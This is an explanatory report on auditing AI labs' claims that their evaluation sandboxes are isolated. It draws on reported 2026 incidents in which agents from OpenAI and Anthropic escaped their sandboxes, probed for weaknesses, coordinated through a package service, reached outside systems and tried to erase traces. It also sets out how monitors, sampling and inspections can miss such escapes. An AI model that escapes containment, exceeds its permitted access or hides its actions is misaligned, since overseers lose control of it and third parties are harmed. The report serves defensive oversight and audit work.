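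Records would have helped with both kinds of failure only if someone had read them and acted on them. Nobody had searched Anthropic's transcripts for break-ins before 23 July. At OpenAI, responders read the evidence on 27 June. They correctly traced the alert to agents that were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network, but the test continued. An inspector who asks for a list of alerts should also ask what staff decided about each one and who had the authority to stop the run. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on both.

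### Careless operation or agents that no sandbox can hold

Anthropic believes its own incidents were closer to a "harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, meaning that it blames the software and procedures around the models more than the models' aims. It has good evidence for this. The path was already open, the models had a false description of their situation, and they pursued the task they were given. The newest of the three models stopped when it recognised a real target, although Anthropic cautions against concluding much from three incidents. If the company is right, careful checks before each test would prevent most repeats.

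Others think this kind of explanation misses the larger problem. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses the model that OpenAI paused in July and objects that a model searching its sandbox for weaknesses is already a failure, whether or not it finds one. OpenAI had written that its earlier models were less persistent and gave up, so a sandbox may have a good record only because the models inside it did not try very hard. That record is weak evidence of how secure the sandbox will be with the next model. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, complains that OpenAI still treats the problem as mostly prosaic.

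An Anthropic test in April supports the critics. Claude Mythos Preview escaped from a restricted sandbox after researchers told it to try. The researcher in charge found out from an unexpected email from the model, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). Because the model was following instructions, the test is evidence of its ability to escape rather than its inclination to do so. An inspector has to assume that ability, since a lab cannot be sure when a model will use it.

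AISI's results also weaken Anthropic's explanation. Mythos 5 acted against real people in a test where internet access was real and permitted, so a false statement about the internet cannot be the only cause of such behaviour. The comparison is imperfect because AISI could not establish what the agents believed about their surroundings, and in some runs a faulty prompt had led them to think the task had no legitimate solution.

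Impossible tasks seem to contribute a great deal to such breaches. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. A lab can make agents less likely to try to escape its sandbox by removing broken tasks and rewarding agents for stopping when they are stuck. OpenAI is working on such rewards. But it runs too many tasks to be sure that all of them are sound, and tests of a model's limits are supposed to include some tasks the model cannot solve.

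The number of runs makes careless operation more dangerous than it used to be. Suppose a sandbox has a small gap that a human intruder might never notice and that only one run in 10,000 (an invented figure) would find. Across 141,006 runs, the number Anthropic reviewed, about 14 would find it, and the chance that none would is less than one in a million. Anthropic can be right that its failure was operational, and the critics can also be right that capable agents make such failures much more likely to lead to a breach.

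Every agent in these cases reached the internet over a connection that physically existed, so the cases cast doubt on settings and software rather than on air gaps. They do not support the critics' strongest claim, that no boundary can be trusted. OpenAI eventually removed the package service from the environment, which closed the path its agents had used in July but could not rule out gaps elsewhere in its systems, such as the one its model found in September.

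## Checking documents, settings and the network boundary

The agents that left sealed sandboxes in 2026 used connections that settings or software should have blocked. Security auditors routinely check both. They read a company's policies, compare its lists, study its firewall rules, question its staff and sometimes try to get through its defences. Only some of this evidence shows what the company's machines do rather than what the company intended.

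### Examine, interview and test

US government assessors check security controls, which are safeguards such as a firewall or a rule about visitors, using the procedures in *SP 800-53A Rev. 5* (2022) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST intends the procedures to verify that a control exists, meets its stated objective and achieves the desired result. A control can meet some of these conditions without meeting all of them. For example, OpenAI's firewall blocked direct internet access, but agents still got out through the package service.

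*Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) adapts these procedures for companies that hold sensitive government data. It describes three methods. Assessors can examine documents, settings or records, interview the people responsible for them, or test a safeguard by operating it under set conditions and comparing what happens with what should happen. They also choose how rigorous the work is (its depth) and how much it covers (its coverage).

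One of Ross and Pillitteri's requirements closely matches Anthropic's claim that its clusters block outbound traffic by default. The assessor has to determine whether the system denies network traffic by default and allows it only by exception. Ross and Pillitteri list evidence for all three assessment methods, including design documents, interviews with administrators and tests of the devices that manage traffic. But assessors choose from these lists and don't have to use a minimum number of methods. One auditor could record "satisfied" after reading a design document and another after trying to send traffic out, so anyone relying on the result needs to know which method the auditor used.

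A bad result can be ambiguous too. Assessors record "other than satisfied" when they find a possible fault, but they may also record it when the company has not given them enough information to decide.

### Policies, network diagrams and inventories

Policies and network diagrams are weak evidence that a sandbox is sealed, because a policy states what a company wants to happen and a diagram shows what its engineers believe they have built. For example, auditors found unlocked racks in the NSA's machine rooms even though the agency had a two-person rule for them. A diagram can also be out of date, so an inspector should compare its date with the date of the last network change.

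Documents are useful for choosing what to check. Inspectors who look for each real connection on the network diagram will find the connections that nobody drew. These matter far more for isolation than missing equipment, which inspectors will find by checking that each item on the diagram exists in the real system.

An inventory lists what a lab has, such as its sandboxes, servers or permitted services. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends checking a developer's inventory of models against its training logs, code stores and deployment systems. An inspector could likewise check a lab's inventory of sandboxes against its cloud bill, because the provider charges for every machine, whether or not the lab has listed it.

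Inspectors can also use the two lists to estimate roughly how many items are missing from both. Suppose a lab's inventory lists 180 sandboxes, the bill lists 190, and 171 appear on both. The inventory therefore includes 90 per cent of the sandboxes on the bill. If it also includes 90 per cent of all sandboxes, its 180 imply a total of about 200. The two lists together contain 199, so about one is probably missing from both. This works only if the lists are independent. If the lab builds its inventory from the bill, the two will match even if both omit machines in another account.

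An incomplete inventory can also leave a clean-up unfinished. In July, OpenAI had to shut down a version of the responsible models that its staff had missed.

### Exported firewall and cloud settings

An export is a copy of the rules held by the device or cloud account that enforces them. It is better evidence than a diagram because the machines act on these rules. An inspector can use it to check specific details, such as which destinations a sandbox may contact, and can read every exception to a rule that blocks traffic by default.

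Many firewalls apply the first rule that matches, so a final rule that blocks everything does not affect traffic that an earlier rule allows. Cloud networks may have separate rules for a virtual computer, the network around it and the whole account, so an export of the rules from one layer may be incomplete. Software can trace all the paths that a set of rules allows more reliably than a person reading thousands of rules, but it cannot trace a path through a device missing from the export.

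The inspector should watch staff make the export, as with the account lists used to check insiders' access. Otherwise, the export may come from a tidier system than the one the agents use.

Many companies also keep their intended settings in files that software uses to build the network. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends reviewing these files. Comparing them with an export from the running system would reveal configuration drift, the gradual departure from the intended settings as people make changes by hand. If the files and the export match, nobody has changed the running system since the last build, but a mistake in the files would appear in both.

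The export should also include the settings of every permitted service, because a rule that allows the sandbox to contact a service does not show what that service can connect to.

### Interviews

For any single rule, an export is better evidence than an engineer's memory. But interviews can add more to an inspection than another export, because engineers may mention things nobody thought to export, such as a temporary connection for a supplier or a second test environment that another team runs.

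Interviews can also reveal that two people understand the same arrangement differently. Anthropic attributed the open connection on Irregular's machines to a misunderstanding between the two companies. If asked whether the machines were offline, either company might have given an honest but false answer. Asking each separately who was responsible for blocking the connection, and who had checked that it was blocked, would have been more useful.

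Specific questions leave less room for confident guesses. An inspector who asks "When did you last try to reach the internet from this sandbox, and what happened?" can look for a record of the event, whereas "Is the sandbox isolated?" invites an opinion. Even a careful witness knows only part of the system, so the inspector should put the same questions to several teams.

### Supervised connection tests

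A connection test shows what the boundary does with real traffic. An administrator starts a sandbox just as they would for a normal run, and the inspector watches while somebody tries to contact outside addresses from inside it. One of these addresses should belong to a server the inspector controls, so that the inspector's own logs record any traffic that reaches it.

A failed connection from the sandbox can mean that the boundary works, that the outside server is down or that somebody mistyped the address. The inspector should therefore try the same connection from a computer known to be online, where it should succeed. It is also useful to contact a permitted service from the sandbox, to confirm that the sandbox's network equipment is working.

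If the outside server receives anything from the sandbox, the claim of no internet access is false. If it receives nothing, the inspector knows only that the paths tried were closed on that machine at that time. Staff could also have prepared a special sandbox for the visit, so the inspector should choose which sandbox to test from the log of recent jobs.

The test has to cover permitted services as well as direct connections, so the inspector should repeat it from the machine that hosts each service. If that machine can reach the internet, the lab can no longer rely on the sandbox's own firewall to keep agents in, although this doesn't prove that agents can use the machine to get out.

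### Independent penetration tests

In a penetration test, hired specialists look for ways through the defences, including flaws that no checklist covers. According to NIST's description, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, testers go beyond automated scanning and try to duplicate an adversary's actions. The test can measure resistance only "within specified constraints", which include time, resources and skills.

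Those constraints determine how much a clean result proves. Two testers who spend two weeks on the sandbox but are barred from testing the package service have not tested the route that OpenAI's agents took. The inspector needs the testers' instructions as well as their findings, and should ask who decided which systems they could not test.

The length of a test also matters. OpenAI's agents reached the internet 36 days after they first wrote to the package service. They were not all working on an escape throughout that period, so testers with a clear goal might have been quicker. But testers given two weeks could also have found nothing, leaving the company with an independent report that appeared to support its claim.

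If penetration testers find a way across the network boundary, that is very strong evidence against a lab's claim of isolation, because they can demonstrate the path. The lab should still ask them to keep looking, because their result no longer applies once the flaw is repaired, and the repaired boundary may have another flaw, as OpenAI's did in July.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certify

Labs often answer questions about security with a certificate or an auditor's report. OpenAI, for example, cites ISO 27001 and SOC 2. Outside auditors do real work for these, but their conclusions are broader than a claim that one sandbox is isolated.

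| Document | What the auditor concludes | Time it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | The company has designed suitable controls for the system it describes | One date |
| SOC 2 Type II | The controls were suitable and also worked | A past period, such as a year |
| ISO 27001 certificate | Within a stated scope, the company manages information security as the standard requires | Usually three years, with yearly checks |

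*SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2*, by the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice, explains that a Type II report adds evidence of how the controls operated over a review period. According to Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Type 2 Report Example* (2026), auditors gather that evidence by asking questions, observing, inspecting documents and repeating some controls themselves. A Type II report can therefore contain genuine tests, but they may not have covered the sandbox.

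The company strongly influences what the audit covers. The Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) explains that management writes the description of the system and asserts that the controls meet the company's commitments to customers. The auditor then gives an opinion on the description and the controls. If a lab describes only the service it sells, its test environments fall outside the report. If it includes them but does not commit to keeping them offline, an auditor may find every control satisfactory without testing whether they are offline.

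Management may also leave a subcontractor's services out of the description, which accountants call carving them out. A lab could carve out a cloud provider or a testing company such as Irregular. The report could then be accurate about the lab but contain no evidence about the machines its agents run on.

A Type II report also covers only a past period. ANS's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), a report on a British technology company, covers 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2025. A similar report on an AI lab would give a customer reading it in October no evidence about a sandbox built in September. SOC 2 reports are also restricted to readers who know the system and its risks, so the public may hear that a lab has one but be unable to see which systems it covers.

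ISO 27001 requires a company to assess its risks, choose controls to address them, check how well the controls work and correct its mistakes. A certificate shows that an outside body found such a process in place. Good management should reduce the number of open connections, but a company can follow the process conscientiously and still have an incorrect firewall rule.

The Cloud Security Alliance advises auditors to confirm that these documents cover the model's training environments and deployment equipment. An inspector should look for the sandbox in the description of the system, then for a test of its outbound connections in the auditor's list of tests. If both are there, a Type II report is useful evidence because it can show things a single visit cannot, for example that staff checked the connections before each of the evaluations the auditor sampled over a year.

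Accountants also offer an examination called SOC for Cybersecurity, which avoids some of these gaps. It normally covers a whole organisation, management stays responsible for controls that outside firms operate, and anyone may read the report. But the Department of Labor comparison notes that a company can narrow the examination to one system or business unit, and the auditor still judges the controls against the company's own security objectives. A lab could make keeping its sandboxes sealed one of those objectives.

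### Cyber inspections at US nuclear plants

American nuclear power plant operators, like AI labs, say that their systems are isolated. The *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026), by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Office of the Inspector General, reports that plants isolate the digital systems that support safety and security from outside networks, including the internet. The NRC still inspects these systems. A federal regulation, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* (eCFR), required operators to submit a cybersecurity plan for NRC approval by 23 November 2009.

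Inspectors can compare a plant with the fixed text of its approved plan, whereas an AI lab can change the wording of its claim from one blog post to the next. The plan describes the plant's measures in detail, usually following an industry template, and the accepted guidance identifies 147 security controls.

In two rounds of inspections since 2022, inspectors identified hundreds of performance deficiencies at nuclear plants. With 55 plants operating, even 200 deficiencies would average nearly two per visit. A deficiency may concern a record or a procedure, and doesn't necessarily mean that anyone could have reached a reactor's controls. But inspectors found these faults even though the operators had a binding rule, an approved plan and months of warning, so a lab that has never had such an inspection should expect some too.

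NRC's *Inspection Procedure 71130 Attachment 10 Cybersecurity* (2026) calls for the inspection team to send its first request for information 120 days before the visit and to ask about particular equipment eight weeks before it. The procedure then provides for one week on site, with about 70 hours of direct inspection by two inspectors, helped by an outside expert. They examine three critical systems, chosen by the harm a failure could cause. The equipment they may select includes boundary devices such as firewalls and data diodes.

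The long notice helps inspectors choose well, but it gives the plant time to tidy up. That time matters more for an AI sandbox that exists for a few minutes than for a reactor's safety system, which may stay the same for years. Inspectors would have to examine the files and software that create the sandboxes, and test a few sandboxes without warning.

Since January 2026, a plant has been able to replace part of the inspection with a realistic test of its network's defences. Inspectors observe for up to 15 hours, and if they judge the test effective, total inspection time falls from about 70 hours to 45. The test can satisfy several requirements, including the one on defensive architecture. The plant runs the test, so inspectors mainly have to judge whether it was hard enough to reveal a fault.

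Even this established regime has limited resources. The NRC Office of the Inspector General called the programme robust and able to adapt to new threats, but found unclear guidance and redundant work. The NRC had 24 qualified cyber inspectors, eight of whom had less than a year's experience. In 2026 it moved from inspecting each plant every two years to every three, after a presidential order to cut unnecessary regulatory burdens. That reduces inspections from 27 to 19 a year. If somebody at a plant opened a connection by mistake on a random day, the next inspection would be 18 months away on average, compared with a year under the old schedule.

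### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

Anthropic now wants checks far more often than that. Its August 2026 rules apply to every organisation that runs hacking tests on its pre-release models with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic also follows them internally. By default, the sandbox has no internet access, and the tester verifies this configuration before every evaluation. The only outside connection is to the model's interface, and the credentials for it stay outside the sandbox.

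Before starting, the tester also has the model study the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape. The tester instructs the model to stop and report if it succeeds, and people supervise closely. There is no internet access during this exercise, and ideally the sandbox sits inside a second one, so that a model that escapes the first is still inside the second.

When the model itself is the penetration tester, it is as capable as the system the sandbox must contain, and it can find paths that a human team might overlook. But the test assumes that the model tries its hardest and reports honestly. An inspector should therefore want a record of traffic reaching the outer sandbox, which would reveal an escape even if the model did not report one. A clean result is also weak evidence that the sandbox would contain a later model with better hacking skills.

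The number of attempts also matters. If only one attempt in 10,000 would find a gap, as in the earlier example, a hundred supervised attempts would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding it, and it would take about 30,000 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance. An attempt aimed at escape should be more likely to find the gap than a run in which the model is working on another task, but one short session is still poor evidence about an evaluation that will run thousands of times. Anthropic recommends testing at length for this reason.

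When an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic says it will work with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that acts outside its permitted scope. An inspector would have to test this monitoring, because there is no closed connection to check.

Anthropic admitted that before July it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. When it later searched transcripts from its own internal evaluations, it found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, so the errors were not confined to Irregular. None of these misconfigurations led to a compromise of outside systems.

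Anthropic has asked its partners to commit to these rules, but it has not published results showing how well the partners follow them. It also did not specify who should perform the check before each evaluation or what record should be kept. If a partner ran 40 evaluations in a month, an inspector could ask for 40 dated results, each naming the machine and the connections tried. These would be much stronger evidence than a single signed statement that staff always check.

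### Finding six bad runs among 141,006

Before the July incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, using automated tools after the runs had finished. The six break-ins among its 141,006 runs show how easily a sample can miss a rare event. If an inspector picks n of the runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six is approximately

1 − (1 − n/141,006)^6

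| Transcripts read | Chance of including at least one of the six |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 36% |
| 55,000 | 95% |

At five minutes per transcript (an invented figure), 55,000 would take nearly 4,600 hours, or more than two years of one person's working time.

The calculation assumes that every run is equally likely to enter the sample, that the transcripts are complete, that six is the true number, and that the reader always recognises a break-in. The last assumption is optimistic, because two of the models were unsure whether their targets were real. If the reader recognises only 80 per cent of break-ins, they would need to read about 69,000 transcripts to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

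Finding no bad runs in a random sample of 1,000 would be weak reassurance. If there had been 420 bad runs instead of six, the sample would still have missed all of them about 5 per cent of the time. An inspector could therefore rule out only totals above about 420 with 95 per cent confidence.

Reading at random is also an inefficient way to look for something specific, such as contact with outside addresses, because software can search every transcript or network log for it. Anthropic reported that four of the six bad runs came from the same fictional scenario, so an inspector who finds one should search that scenario's other runs before taking another random sample.

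A connection test would have detected the fault even faster, because the connection on Irregular's machines was open whether or not a model used it. A reader could detect the fault from a transcript only if a model had found the connection, used it to attack somebody and left a recognisable trace, which happened in just six runs.

The test can find an open connection only if it runs on an affected machine, though. Suppose a testing company has 200 environments and three have an open connection. Testing 20 at random would find at least one of the three only about 27 per cent of the time. But a script can try the same connection from all 200 in minutes, so an inspector has no good reason to test only a sample. Reading every transcript takes far longer, and it reveals an open connection only after a model has used it.

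A simple connection test misses flaws like those at OpenAI, so an inspector still has to search the records of what the agents did.

### Unknown flaws and changes made the next day

Every rule in a firewall can be correct while the software that applies the rules, or a service behind the firewall, has an undiscovered flaw. Inspectors can check for known flaws. The NRC suggests that its teams consult the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue, to help choose which equipment to inspect at a plant that has made no design changes. The catalogue could not have included the flaws that OpenAI's agents used in the package service, because nobody had reported them.

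A lab can reduce this risk by removing services, and an inspector can count the remaining ones and ask why each is necessary. But the lab cannot remove the software that separates a cloud sandbox from its neighbours, and that software may also have undiscovered flaws.

Later changes to a system can also make an accurate finding false. An engineer may open a connection to fix an urgent fault and forget to close it, or a supplier's update may restore an old setting. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. They also propose combining periodic deep inspections with reviews after major changes and automated monitoring for configuration drift.

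An inspector testing a sandbox could record a cryptographic fingerprint of its settings, a short code that changes if any setting changes. If the running system's fingerprint later differs, the finding is no longer valid and someone needs to repeat the test. A matching fingerprint would show that the settings were the same as on the day of the test, but an agent might since have found a flaw that was already there during the test.

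## Physical inspection, traffic measurement and hardware attestation

An inspector usually gets a firewall's rules, or a fingerprint of its settings, from a machine that the lab controls. The inspector can rely less on the lab by tracing cables, measuring traffic with separate equipment, or obtaining a record that a chip has signed with a key the lab does not hold. This evidence is harder to fake than a document, but each kind covers only part of an isolation claim.

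Several research groups have designed checks like these for AI data centres, mostly for treaties between rival states. The groups therefore assume that a company and its government might cheat together, and that the inspectors might be spies. An auditor invited by a lab will usually face less determined deception and can use the same methods with fewer precautions.

### Tracing the cables

Every wired connection to the outside has to pass through a wall, floor or ceiling. An inspector can list those openings, follow each cable to the equipment at its inner end, and compare the result with the network plan. One cable can contain several hundred glass fibres, and each can carry a separate connection, so the inspector has to count the fibres in use at the panel where the cable ends. The inspector can also ask the telecommunications company how many fibres it supplies to the building. Unused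 fibres need a cap and a numbered seal, since somebody could connect one after the visit.

Inspectors can easily overlook connections that have nothing to do with AI. Cooling equipment and power meters may report to their suppliers over the internet. Many servers also contain a small management computer with its own network port, so staff can restart the server remotely. A diagram of "the AI network" may omit all of these, even though the cables end in the same racks.

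The best time to inspect a data centre is during construction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests borrowing design information verification from the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear plants during construction to check that the plants match their declared design and have no hidden rooms or pipes. An inspector in a half-built data centre could see ducts that floors and racks will later cover. Once they are covered, the inspector has to lift floor panels or trust the drawings.

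*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, recommends a thorough inspection at the start. Inspectors would then return when the lab replaces equipment, when they have a reason to ask, and at random. The researchers think frequent inspections of every chip would be infeasible because millions of AI chips are in use.

For a sandbox in the cloud, this work has the more modest purpose of showing which devices the traffic must pass through, so that the inspector knows which devices' settings to check.

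### Looking for radios

A wireless transmitter needs no cable through the wall and can be a small part of a circuit board. An inspector can look for aerials, read the manufacturers' parts lists and open some of the machines, but opening a sample is likely to miss a single transmitter. If one of 10,000 servers contains one, opening 500 at random gives a 5 per cent chance of finding it. A radio receiver can cover the whole room, but it will not detect a transmitter that is switched off during the visit.

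Harack and colleagues conclude that it is unclear how anyone could reliably verify that a facility is air-gapped. To claim that a data centre has only its monitored connections, a lab would have to show that no other hardware inside could send a signal out, and that nobody could bring such hardware in unnoticed. They explain that this is getting harder because transmitters, and the drones that could deliver them, keep shrinking.

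Keeping secret transmissions below kilobits per second may be feasible. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, considers this much more achievable than eliminating them. The draft proposes that inspectors install permanent sensors to detect suspicious radio signals and sound. The sensors would send out nothing except an alarm. As with the slow covert channels described earlier, the limit on transmission speed would protect the weights but not a decryption key or an agent's instructions.

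### Checking a data diode

A typical data diode has a light source on one side and a light sensor on the other, joined by a glass fibre. Data can travel only from the source to the sensor, so the inspector needs to know which direction the lab's claim requires. A diode meant to keep weights in would let them out, and block software updates, if it were installed backwards. Operators have good reasons to point some diodes outward, such as to send logs to a monitoring team, but an outward diode is no evidence that weights stay in.

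A label on the casing is weak evidence that data can flow only one way. The inspector can watch staff try to send a test file each way and confirm that only one arrives. Checking the parts is better still, because a side with no light source cannot send anything through the fibre. Cankaya's design requires a receiving side without a laser and a sending side without a sensor. It also adds a splitter so that the data's owner can watch for light travelling the wrong way.

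The inspector must then look for a way around the diode. Ordinary network software needs a reply to each message, so an engineer may add a return cable to make a program work. Two diodes facing opposite ways also form a two-way connection, even if each works perfectly.

### Measuring traffic with a network tap

A network tap gives the inspector a separate copy of whatever passes through a cable, so the lab cannot change the inspector's count of the traffic by editing its own logs. The simplest tap is an optical splitter, two glass fibres fused together so that part of the light goes to the inspector's equipment. The splitter contains no electronics, so both sides can examine it under a microscope.

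A tap that measures the volume of outgoing traffic provides much stronger evidence about stolen weights on a research cluster than on one that serves the public, because heavy normal traffic can hide a theft. Suppose, with invented figures, that a research cluster with no outside customers sends out five gigabytes a day. A thief who copied out a terabyte in one day would multiply that traffic by about 200. But a public cluster that answers 500 million requests a day, at four kilobytes each, sends out two terabytes a day. If a thief disguised stolen data as 1 per cent of those answers, a terabyte would leave in 50 days and the daily total would barely change.

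An inspector can measure the volume of encrypted traffic and see where each message went, when, and how long it was, but cannot tell whether a message contains an answer or part of a model. Baker and colleagues point out that a lab could share its decryption keys, though this might weaken its security. The inspector could still miss information in the decrypted traffic because, as Harack and colleagues warn, a lab could hide data in digits that look like random noise.

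Researchers are trying to close that gap by rerunning some of a model's work. If the same request produces exactly the same answer on a trusted machine, the answer could not have carried hidden data. This is difficult because AI chips may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI of a meeting it co-hosted that May, describes a Harvard University prototype that overcomes this problem.

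An escaping agent's messages are short, so their destination is more informative than their volume. A tap on the outer connection of OpenAI's package service would have recorded the addresses that agents contacted in the summer of 2026, and an address unrelated to software packages would have stood out. A tap between the sandbox and the service would have recorded only permitted traffic. The inspector therefore has to choose carefully which cable to tap. A cloud provider's cable may mix the lab's traffic with that of many other customers.

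*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a way to keep a complete record of a data centre's traffic without giving the inspector the data. A tap on every wire that carries information in or out would send the inspector only fingerprints of the traffic, and the lab would keep the traffic itself. The inspector could later pick a fingerprint and require the lab to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. The lab would fail the check if data were missing or if it submitted invented data, which would not match the fingerprint.

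Such a record would have helped in July 2026, when some of OpenAI's agents tried to erase traces of their work, because they could not have reached the fingerprints. But the auditor checks only a sample of the records. Cankaya calculates that if 300 random records all pass, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of all records are false. Nearly 10,000 records in a million could still be false. The method is therefore good at exposing a large undeclared project, but it is poor at finding an escape that took a dozen messages.

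### How attestation works

Attestation uses a signature, made with a key locked inside a chip, to show which software a machine is running. A lab can send an inspector any fingerprint it likes, but it cannot easily forge this signature. The verifier (whoever wants the proof) can be anywhere in the world. The process has five steps.

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip and vouches for a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
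2. When the machine starts, a small built-in program takes a fingerprint of the next piece of software before running it. That piece does the same for the one after it, and so on.
3. The verifier sends a random number, so that the lab cannot reuse an old reply.
4. The chip signs the fingerprints and the random number with its secret key.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of software that somebody has reviewed.

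If everything matches, the verifier has good evidence that a genuine chip started the reviewed software. A lab could use this to show that its firewall runs the version an auditor examined. It could also show that the rules are unchanged, provided the machine fingerprints the rules file as well as the program.

The company that made the hardware or software normally supplies the correct fingerprints for the comparison. Baker and colleagues suggest that, if the verifier distrusts that company, the verifier and the lab simulate a correct start-up together and record the results.

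The signed record can also go out of date, because someone could replace the software after start-up. The verifier therefore has to repeat the request, ideally at unpredictable times. Harack and colleagues suggest requests every few seconds, which would leave little time for tampering. They add that AI chips often break down, so a missing reply is not reliable evidence of tampering.

### Why a correct signature does not prove isolation

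Attestation shows what software is on a particular machine, but not which cables run to it, what the neighbouring machines can reach, or whether the lab has undeclared machines.

In the 2026 incidents, attestation would have helped only if the verifier had also known that the approved software was safe and that the surrounding network blocked the traffic. OpenAI's package service had flaws that nobody knew about. A genuine copy of flawed software has the correct fingerprint, so a verifier could have received a perfect match on the day the agents first got through. On Irregular's machines, the sandbox software could have been exactly the approved version while the internet connection was open.

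Confidential computing chips combine attestation with encryption of the data they process, so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read it. *AViD Workshop 2026* <!-- -->reports that current versions are typically unsuitable for large-scale training or use of the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory.

Harack and colleagues noted that NVIDIA advertised its newer Blackwell chips as able to do this across large clusters at close to normal speed, so the limit may not last.

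Physical tampering is a harder problem, because the lab, or the data centre it rents from, has the chips in its own building and can work on them for as long as it likes. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, confidential computing typically gives limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and the verifier also has to trust the manufacturer and its handling of the keys. Harack and colleagues point out that NVIDIA did not intend confidential computing on its Hopper chips to withstand such attacks. Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can sign false records that look genuine.

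Related products have a mixed record. Researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security technologies of this kind in 2024, according to an Intel count that Baker and colleagues cite. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with an update, but fixing a flaw in the hardware itself usually requires replacing the chip. Replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

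Attestation works best when combined with physical checks. Locked enclosures, cameras and seals make it harder to tamper with a chip unnoticed, which makes the chip's signature more trustworthy.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a lab prove that it ran a stated computation correctly without revealing the private data involved. For example, a lab could publish a fingerprint of a model's weights and later prove that a particular answer came from those weights without revealing them. The verifier checks the proof mathematically, so it does not need to trust the lab's chips.

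The proofs take far more computing than the work they describe. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds (about 13 minutes) on one AI chip to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) by a model with 13 billion parameters. Researchers at the AViD workshop reported rapid progress and thought real-time proofs for frontier models could plausibly arrive in the coming years.

Faster proofs would still not settle an isolation claim, because a proof shows only that a particular computation took place, not what else the lab's machines did or what they were connected to. A lab could prove that every answer it sold came from the right model while another machine in the same room sent the weights abroad.

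### Which parts of the designs exist

The published designs combine off-the-shelf equipment with equipment that nobody has built. Most of the entries below come from a draft by Cankaya, who invites readers to find mistakes in it.

| Part | State |
|---|---|
| Optical splitters, network taps and data diodes | On sale; Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to copy and time-stamp traffic at its Frankfurt exchange |
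| Taps that send out only fingerprints, checked by both sides | Published design; the demonstration device is still a proposal |
| Filters that remove hidden messages from network traffic | University prototype on a reprogrammed switch; nobody has built the hard-wired version a treaty would probably need |
| Attestation and confidential computing | Built into some current AI chips, with the limits described above |
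| Cheap enclosures and radio jamming for whole data centres | Components exist, but engineers have yet to demonstrate a system that factories could produce in quantity |
| A neutral data centre that both sides have inspected | Proposal |

The designers expect the missing parts to be fairly quick to make. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that demonstrating their tap would cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus comparatively cheap materials. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused effort. New security features inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI hardware. They expect a full system for checking data centres to take a few years of serious work.

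Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and to take weeks or months to install. These are targets rather than estimates. For a cluster worth ten billion dollars, even 1 per cent would be 100 million. The draft leaves basic questions open, such as how to install the taps securely and supply them with power.

The groups disagree about how far to trust chips. Baker and colleagues treat security features inside AI chips as one of six largely independent layers of verification, alongside network taps, physical sensors and three kinds of evidence from people. They think such features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but expect that the current ones can be circumvented. Cankaya would avoid any chip that both sides have to trust. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build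 shared electronics for treaty inspections and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Cankaya's draft therefore proposes that each side check the other's results on its own computers, and that both sides inspect only parts such as glass splitters.

Cheap, established tools are the useful ones for an auditor who wants to check an isolation claim this year. A lab could fit a splitter and an independent traffic counter to a research cluster's outside connections using existing technology. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes many of the other approaches as not yet ready for use at scale.

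### What nuclear inspectors can do that AI inspectors cannot

The IAEA has spent decades checking equipment and material it does not own. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements of uranium or plutonium. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras. A seal can show that someone has opened a container, though it cannot prevent this, because it is hard to open and close again without leaving a trace. Inspectors record the unique pattern inside each metal seal before fitting it and check the pattern again after removing it.

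If the seal is intact and the camera recorded without a break, the inspectors can accept their earlier measurement without repeating it. The IAEA calls this unbroken knowledge of an item "continuity of knowledge". Many states have also agreed to visits at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if the inspectors are already on the site, which leaves little time to hide anything large.

| Practice | Use at an AI cluster | What it would miss |
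|---|---|---|
| Accounting for material | Count the drives, chips and network devices | A copied file, because the original is still there |
| Seals | Close off unused ports, spare fibres, rack doors and the casing of a data diode | Data that leaves through a permitted connection |
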